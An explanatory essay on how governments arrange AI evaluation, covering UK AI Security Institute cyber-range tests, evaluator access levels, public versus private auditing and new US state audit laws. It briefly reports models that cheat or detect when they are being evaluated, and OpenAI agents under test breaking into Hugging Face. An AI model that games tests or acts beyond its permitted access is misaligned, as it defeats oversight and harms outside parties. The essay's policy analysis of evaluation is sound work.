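# Why governments differ on whether the state should build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems

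## What does it mean for a state to evaluate AI systems?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments care most about evaluating frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. The companies that build these models test them, as do a small number of private and non-profit evaluators and, since 2023, governments. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, by 2026 eleven jurisdictions had set up "AI safety institutes" or similar bodies to test models.

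Governments disagree over who should test AI systems and with what authority. Some employ scientists who run the tests themselves. Others leave testing to the companies, pay outsiders to do it, require it by regulation, or wait for an ally's results.

### One test, start to finish

In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Part of the test took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range that imitates a company's network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and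 completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

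It then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, which may be more than the public versions will do for a customer.

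The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties" and adds that they are not a pass/fail test. One reason for this caution is that completing an attack shows a model is capable of it, whereas a model that fails may have lacked time, the right prompt, or the chance to show the skill in question. Mythos Preview failed on another range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the institute learned little about its skill with industrial controls. The model also kept improving up to the limit of the computing budget that the testers had set.

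### How much of the model the evaluator sees

An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer lets the evaluator see and change. Specialists distinguish three levels of access.

- **Black-box access** covers inputs and outputs only. The evaluator types something in and reads what comes back.
- **Grey-box access** adds some of the model's internals, or special permissions. The evaluator might see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on data of the evaluator's choosing.
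- **White-box access** opens the full internals, including the numbers that pass through the network as it computes an answer.

Deeper access mainly reduces the risk that evaluators miss something. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box results depend heavily on how skilfully they prompt the model. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. But access also creates risks for the developer. Outsiders who see output probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and architecture, and those who study its safeguards learn how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators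 work through an interface.

Researchers use these labels differently. One example is access to a model with its safeguards off, as in the Zero Energy test. Charnock and colleagues list the ability to disable safety filters under black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts models without safety training in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and company documents. A government that has secured "black-box access" may therefore be able to test a model without its safeguards, or may not, depending on the details.

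The time evaluators have also limits what they can test. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, whereas the UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run their existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

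### Developing, collecting, judging

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any audit or evaluation into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence. The question of who tests a model therefore applies to each step separately.

One example is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score a model. Someone first has to choose or write tasks that match the purpose of the test, which may take knowledge of biology or weapons as well as of AI. Someone then has to run the model on those tasks, which often takes substantial engineering. Finally, someone has to read the scores, decide whether more tests or corrective measures are needed, and write the report.

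The work on Zero Energy, a cyber range, can be divided the same way. The UK institute developed the range in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. It collected evidence by running the models on the range; GPT-6.2 Astra alone made 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In judging the results, the institute worked out what the runs showed about the models, and the NCSC concluded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

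Public bodies took all three steps here, but they do not have to. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. In nuclear plant cybersecurity, the operators' own staff help collect the evidence and public bodies judge it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. A state can also leave every step to the manufacturer. The study shows that the steps can be divided among different parties, but it does not measure how well each regime works or show which division is best for AI.

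### Five ways to arrange it

Five basic arrangements follow from different answers to who takes which step.

| Arrangement | Who develops the test | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state tests with its own staff | The state | The state | The state |
| The state commissions outsiders | The state, the outsiders or both | The outsiders | The state, using the outsiders' report |
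| The state accredits private evaluators | Evaluators, within requirements the state approves | The evaluators | The evaluators; the state judges their competence |
| The state accepts the developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state may read the results |
| The state relies on another state's findings | The other state | The other state | The other state; the government at home decides what to do about them |

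Testing with its own staff gives a government the most control over what is tested, but it also requires the most resources: scientists whom AI companies also want to hire, computing power, and access to the models. The UK institute is the clearest example, though it has never worked alone. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published soon after the institute was founded, reported 22 partner organisations that helped with "government-led evaluations". This is commissioning, or close to it, because outsiders supply skill and labour while the government decides what to test.

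Accreditation involves the state less directly. An authority formally recognises that an evaluator is competent to do a given kind of test, and customers choose from the recognised firms. Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors appointed by a public body from those chosen by the audited company, and warn that the latter have a reason to be lenient because they want to be hired again. In Britain, accreditation for AI evaluators is still a proposal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose that the UK institute help set requirements for testing AI in uses such as critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify private firms that meet them.

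A government that makes no decision about evaluation accepts the developer's own tests by default. This was the general situation in 2023, when the UK government wrote in the founding paper for its AI Safety Institute that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. The companies know their models best, but they also have a financial interest in how the tests turn out.

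Relying on another state is the cheapest option and perhaps the only realistic one for many countries. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) notes that not every country has the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems. Even countries that have both may not get access to the systems. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. Other governments could read what the institute published. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said afterwards that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

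Most countries mix these arrangements. Britain tests with its own staff, brings in partners, and still leaves a lot of testing to developers. The American body, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and since renamed twice, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, which can all still test their own models. Japan founded an institute in 2024 and planned from the start to draw on evaluations from institutes abroad. One body can also hold several roles. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop whose participants variously imagined institutes as evaluators of models, developers of standards and coordinators of third parties. Asking which steps a government takes for which kind of test is therefore more useful than asking whether it has an institute.

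### Testing is one power, stopping a release is another

An evaluator finds things out about AI systems, while a regulator can require, forbid and punish. People often confuse the two roles, partly because the same authority does both in industries such as aviation. In AI, they have mostly developed separately.

The UK institute has tested many frontier models but cannot block their release. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator" and bears no responsibility for release decisions. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still said that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The institute also cannot require companies to give it access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and that its early access lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after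 the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from it.

The European Union began with legal power. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand information from developers and impose sanctions, but that doesn't mean it can test frontier models itself. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) thought it unlikely that the EU planned to work at the leading edge of evaluation except by partnering with Britain and the United States, given its resources, staff and access to the top companies. They made that forecast in the Office's first year. A regulator with legal power but few testers has to get its evidence from somebody else, quite possibly from the company it regulates.

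There is a case for keeping evaluation separate from regulation. Araujo and colleagues argue that the early institutes could stay small, expert and quick because they had no regulatory powers, and so avoided the procedures and political fights that come with them. They also suggest that the institutes still had some leverage as part of a government, since a company that refused to cooperate might invite stricter laws. The amount of leverage presumably depends on whether companies believe those laws would follow.

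### Where the institutes came from

Testing has been separate from regulation since the first of these bodies, which began as a research team. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large models that underlie many AI products, with an initial £100 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, later recalled in an AISI progress report that the responsible department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June. The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced plans for an AI Safety Institute (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The taskforce became the institute a week later, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, companies had normally just briefed officials about the risks of their models, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*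 (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024). At Bletchley they committed to independent testing. The summit's declaration was signed by 28 countries, including China and the United States, but a smaller group of 11 agreed with the leading companies to collaborate on safety evaluations (AISI, *Fourth progress report*).

The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave": technical bodies inside government, focused on safety evaluations and without regulatory powers. Canada promised an institute that April, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out their ambition to build an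 international network. This became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

The Seoul texts did not commit any government to a particular institutional model. The leaders' statement annexed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) praises "public and/or government-backed institutions" that facilitate research, testing "and/or" guidance. The declaration expresses support for safety institutes, research programmes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies". A government could therefore sign without doing any testing. Variengien and Martinet noted that two months later, four of the signatories (Australia, France, Germany and Italy) had yet to announce a dedicated body.

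## When is a public body the better evaluator?

The Seoul texts left each government to decide whether to test AI models. Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in industries that governments have supervised for much longer, such as aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that a public body should carry out AI tests itself when the risks are serious and poorly understood, the information is sensitive, and the developer's claims are expensive to check. Private firms could do much of the remaining work under public supervision.

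### Nine industries, seven scores

Eight of the nine regimes in the study are American: certification of aircraft, authorisation of radio devices, approval of medical software, audits of company accounts, oversight of credit ratings, and cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

For each industry the researchers rated seven factors as low, medium or high. They could not measure most of these directly, so they used stand-ins. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality:

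- uncertainty about the risks (stand-in: the length of the relevant international standards, and the share still in draft)
- harm to outsiders (how Britain's National Risk Register rates a typical accident)
- the cost of verification (how invasive the tests are)
- the sensitivity of the information (the strictest secrecy rules that apply to it)

The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills auditors need (approximated by salaries), and public attention (approximated by the number of news search results).

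If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66, aviation 2.43, medical software 2.29 and online platforms 2. These are the only four industries in which public bodies help to develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. Credit ratings (1.5), accounting and radio devices (both 1.43) score lowest, and private parties do most of the evaluation there.

The individual factors fit the pattern less well than their average does. Medical software rates low on sensitivity, yet the Food and Drug Administration is deeply involved in assessing it. Radio devices rate high on sensitivity because of export controls, yet private auditors test them. The researchers also concede that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary. With only nine cases and such rough proxies, the pattern is suggestive at best.

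AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86. The low end is just below power-grid cybersecurity, where the regulator mostly helps write the rules, and the high end is above nuclear plants. The range is wide because the researchers left six of the seven ratings open. Harm to outsiders and the sensitivity of the information could each be low or high, and every other factor except public attention could be medium or high. The scores therefore don't establish whether AI belongs with aircraft or with accounting. Someone who expects catastrophic harm but chooses the lowest available rating for everything else gets a 2, the same as online platforms. Given the cyber results of 2026, someone scoring AI today would probably lean towards the upper end.

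A more basic limit is that the study doesn't measure how well each regime works. Stein and colleagues assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. But governments may have put their own inspectors into nuclear plants because voters were afraid, or because some department already had the engineers, and the researchers acknowledge that such history shaped the regimes. They briefly compared the American regimes with British and European ones and found no major differences. This helps a little, but it doesn't show whether public inspectors do a better job than private ones would.

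### From an industry's risks to an evaluator

Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical a particular test is. If it is very critical, the evaluator has to be independent of the developer, which means a public body or a private firm that the public body appoints. The government then considers efficiency, which depends on who has or could build the staff, skill and access, and on how many tests there will be. A large volume favours private firms because they can expand faster. Finally, the government picks the type of evaluator whose strengths fit those needs.

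Criticality is low for a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. The evaluator sends the questions to the model over a public interface and software marks the answers, so nobody needs to see inside the model. The method is standard, and the results would not help an attacker. On efficiency, the study estimates that one to three people can run an automated benchmark in a week, and many organisations employ such people. The decision procedure therefore assigns the benchmark to a private evaluator, while a public body checks that the evaluator is competent.

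Even a simple benchmark may become work for the state if its questions must be kept secret, because the information is then sensitive. Developers can train a model on a test's questions, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) compares to seeing the exam paper in advance. The institute, a British research organisation, suggested that governments could keep some test sets secret, and noted that they would need in-house expertise to create their own. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), the American standards agency NIST has since announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data.

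The answer is different for a white-box test for help with biological weapons, in which evaluators examine the model's internals, build tools around it and try to draw out instructions it would normally withhold. The potential harm to outsiders is catastrophic and hard to estimate. There is no standard procedure, and a successful test produces material that could help an attacker. The study estimates that a test of this depth would occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, including weapons specialists and machine-learning engineers.

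All four components of criticality are high here, so the evaluator should be a public body or an appointee. Concerns about efficiency don't change this, because so few companies build frontier models that even a slow-moving agency can manage the number of tests. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from similar facts but recommends that private auditors do most of the work, while the state sets and enforces the rules. It argues that governments are badly placed to audit AI because the technology changes quickly and auditing it takes rare skills and sustained access to confidential details. It adds that private auditing keeps control over AI oversight from collecting in one institution. Both proposals combine public and private roles, but they seem to disagree about the most dangerous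 tests. The main question is whether it is easier to give a state agency speed and skill or to give a private auditor independence.

The better evaluator may also change over time. In several of the nine industries, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned from years of direct access, used that experience to write guidelines, and then let private auditors take over some of the work. If AI follows the same path, state testing would partly serve to standardize evaluation enough for private auditors to take on some of it. An agency that had never tested AI systems would find it harder to judge when evaluation was standard enough.

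### Who should write the tests

The procedure above mostly concerns running tests and judging the results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier task of developing the tests and distinguishes four approaches.

A state institute can develop a test entirely in-house. This protects secrets and keeps the work independent of companies, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up evaluators elsewhere. The institute can instead contract outside experts to work with its staff, which brings in specialist skill but requires more coordination. It can also give grants to third parties who work independently. Several groups can then experiment and replicate one another's work, although the state sees less of how they made the test. Finally, companies can develop tests themselves. They have the expertise and the model, but they also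 have an interest in a flattering result.

Thurnherr and colleagues first rule out any candidate evaluator that lacks the necessary skills, security clearance, model access or money, then compare the rest on speed and independence. A developer with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could tell whether its test worked. If serious harm is near and no adequate test exists, the fastest capable group should develop one.

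In their examples, the choice of evaluator depends on the details of the test. A white-box test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may draw on classified information and needs deep access to the model, so the state should develop it. An uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task that could contribute to misuse, addresses almost the same danger but uses only unclassified information. For this study, they recommend that the state fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse.

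Britain kept development of Zero Energy inside government, although a full cyber range is a bigger undertaking than the black-box tests Thurnherr and colleagues have in mind.

### Classified knowledge and the state's own decisions

Access to classified knowledge is the one advantage of a public body that a private evaluator cannot easily buy. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are difficult, and governments classify some of that knowledge. Some people in private industry hold clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues point out that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. This is presumably part of the reason intelligence agencies are becoming evaluators. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access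 to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the US National Security Agency has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overstating the importance of classified knowledge. Much biological testing checks whether a model can explain laboratory methods or help when an experiment fails, and writing such questions doesn't require a security clearance. Classified knowledge therefore justifies a core of state testing, which could be quite small, but not having the state test everything.

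A separate argument is that governments must make their own decisions about AI, whether or not they regulate it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lists questions that officials in Washington face: at what capability openly downloadable models become an unacceptable biological risk, how far behind Chinese developers are and what follows for export controls, and whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure. It wants an expert team inside government to work on these questions. A ministry could buy the answers from outside, but it would still need someone who could judge their quality.

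This argument has persuaded some people who dislike AI regulation. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025 in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, criticises the Biden administration's safety policies at length but calls measuring catastrophic AI risks "obviously a government function". On this view, governments exist to protect people from dangers such as pandemics and large cyberattacks. The institute's lack of regulatory power was an advantage, because the institute could inform the government without restricting anyone.

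The essay also argues that state testers could be useful in ordinary commerce. When a hospital wants to buy an AI system for patient records, its regulator may demand a careful job without being able to define one. Better tests would let the regulator write a specific rule and let the hospital know when it had complied. No institute could write tests for every industry, so the essay proposes that the state publish tools and guidelines that others can use to build their own.

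### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimate that direct testing would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction like the United States. They counted the staff who do comparable work at American agencies, divided that number by the relevant industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The last column below repeats the calculation for an industry six times as large.

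| American regime | Actual staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | For a $25 billion AI industry | For a $150 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | 7,500–12,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 | 3,600–5,400 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 14 | 250–400 | 1,500–2,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 600–1,200 |

The larger figure is no longer hypothetical. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at close to $70 billion in September 2026, and EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, puts Anthropic's at about $81 billion at the end of October. The comparison is loose because these are worldwide sales and the $25 billion was American. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, add that the two companies book sales through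 cloud platforms differently, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. Still, the companies' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, so a staffing plan tied to revenue would have been out of date before the agency had finished hiring.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the growth. Public bodies are heavily involved in nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices, yet the estimates for a $25 billion industry range from 100 to 2,000 staff. The nuclear figure is especially uncertain. It compares 36 staff, which the study rounds to 40, with a market of about $0.36 billion, a number based on guesses about how worldwide spending on energy cybersecurity is divided. Using 36 staff gives a ratio of 100 per billion dollars, but the study's appendix prints 66.67. The higher ratio would raise the AI estimate to 2,500. The ratio would have been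 far lower if the study had divided by sales of nuclear electricity instead of spending on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, just as it divided by sales of aircraft for aviation.

### Objections to state testing

Public-sector pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit on this scale. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell investments as reasons the American government cannot compete with industry. It recommends that Congress create a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. A small team can still be very good. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the American testing body has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The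 Institute for Progress proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the body. It is less clear whether a government could hire several hundred such people. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when demand rises.

State testers are also exposed to politics, since a new administration can cut their budget or discourage an inconvenient finding. Stein and colleagues add that individual staff may hope for a later job at a company they test. Private evaluators face similar pressure from their customers, so moving the work out of government replaces dependence on politicians with dependence on customers. Legislation can partly protect an agency's mission. Thurnherr and colleagues also want a range of independently funded evaluators, so that some outside testing would continue if the state institute's budget were cut.

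An official test may reassure people more than it should. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model is safe, because laboratory results do not guarantee the same behaviour in use and a customer who trains the model further can undo its safeguards. Private tests have the same weakness, but the public is probably more likely to overlook it when a government runs the test. The institute recommended combining tests with incident reporting and monitoring after release. An agency can also publish what its test left out, as the UK government's institute did with Mythos Preview.

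Some state testing will duplicate what companies have already done, but this is not necessarily wasteful, because the companies have a stake in the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks the state institutes, but it explains why a second test has value. State testers can also compare rival developers' products. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

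The science of testing AI is still immature, so any large investment in it is risky. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found no agreed set of methods, and no theory comparable to the one behind safety tests in aerospace. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the private evaluator METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than elsewhere.

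Stein and colleagues instead conclude from this immaturity that public bodies should run tests now to build the expertise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, as they fund other scientific measurement. Weak methods are still a reason to delay giving the results legal force. The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked the possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were, with exploratory research first and mandatory testing before release last.

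## Can private evaluators do the work under public supervision?

A state that tested only the most dangerous capabilities would still leave most evaluation to others. Several proposals would give private organisations nearly all of it, including tests of the most capable models. The state would set the goals, license the evaluators and discipline those that did poor work. Supporters include AI companies as well as groups that want much stricter oversight of them.

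### A market for regulators

The most ambitious version comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, a government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a licence, private regulators must show that their methods achieve the outcome. The law requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps auditing the regulators to check that they still achieve the outcome.

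Besides testing, these private regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor their customers and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark also expect them to invent new tools, because a better tool would win customers. A regulator of banks might build software that samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI handled them.

Hadfield and Clark think governments often leave the details of AI rules to industry standards bodies because they lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into precise requirements. This does little harm when everyone shares the goal, as when a private institute in Philadelphia drew up safety standards for steam boilers in 1836 to prevent explosions. But a standard on bias in AI systems involves contested choices about fairness, and the engineers who write it do not answer to voters. Citizens may also have to pay a lot to read it. Hadfield and Clark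 paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had published by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share copies. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make the value judgements and leave private firms to work out the methods.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* argues that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how far they achieve public goals, because the government would hold all of them to the same outcome.

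This answer works only if the government can measure the outcome. If a regulator fails to stop fraud, the losses will appear in a bank's accounts fairly soon. There are no comparable figures for AI-assisted pandemics. A lax regulator of frontier models could look as good as a strict one for years, and the first visible failure might be a catastrophe. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

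Private regulators would also need experts, and many of the best experts work for AI companies or own shares in them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring experts to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Each of these rules would make the regulators more independent but would also make it harder for them to recruit.

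### What the American states enacted

American legislators have taken up parts of this model. Their bills call an accredited private evaluator an independent verification organisation (IVO). The best-known bill is California's SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, a group that promotes the idea.

SB 813 became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to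 write safety standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not master every industry that uses AI. Amendments in August 2026 also removed the commission and its standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still called the framework premature.

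Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from auditing the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law.

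Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can see all materials they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and they must explain how they handle conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards or practices exist for frontier AI.

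California will therefore have officially recognised evaluators, but nobody will be required to use them. Illinois will require audits without first deciding who is fit to do them. Both laws also mainly concern compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without running any new tests on a model.

California's approach has some logic, because a state that sets rules for auditors first may find it easier to require audits later. California's legislators had tried several times to require audits, but each time the bill lost the requirement or the governor vetoed it. Business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit, by what standards, and with what accountability.

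Other legislatures have moved more cautiously. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill containing a voluntary pilot. In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, came closest to a full regulatory market. It would have the federal testing body license IVOs and require large frontier developers to retain one twice a year. In July, the draft's sponsors introduced part of it, including independent audits, as the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

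### Auditing the whole company

These laws do not specify what a good audit would examine. Miles Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed answer in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably gain work if governments adopted the proposal.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a sound test of one model can give a false picture of the risk. A developer may have an unreleased model, used only by its own staff, with far wider permissions than the public product. The version an evaluator tested may have different filters or tools from the one customers use a month later. A thief who copies a model can run it without any of the safeguards the evaluator checked. Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware, security and decision-making, and interview its staff.

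The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. At the first, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best current practice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an early example. At the second level, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do audits at the third or fourth level, so companies could not comply with a law that required them today.

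Private auditors would answer to an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects accounting firms. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job.

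Some supporters also expect auditors to work honestly to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the risk of collapse had not stopped Andersen from approving them. Congress created the accounting oversight board in response to Enron and similar scandals, which suggests that it no longer trusted reputation to keep auditors honest.

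### What evaluators depend on today

METR, based in California, and Apollo Research, based in London, currently work without any such system. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer can limit their time, withhold the model's internals, or exclude models for internal use. It can also update a model after release without inviting them to test it again. Confidential contracts usually set the terms, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

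Publication matters because an evaluator that finds a problem may be unable to tell anyone. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. METR at least disclosed this condition in the report, so readers could take it into account.

A contract can bar even paying customers from testing an AI product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license an AI product when it noticed a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school negotiated the clause away. An evaluator that wants early access to a frontier model has less bargaining power, since it may have nothing else to offer the developer.

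Money creates a similar dependence. METR has relied mainly on donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those agents, according to a report on the page *California is deciding who may verify AI* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an outside investigator may not be able to afford the next inquiry of this size if the company under investigation declines to pay for it.

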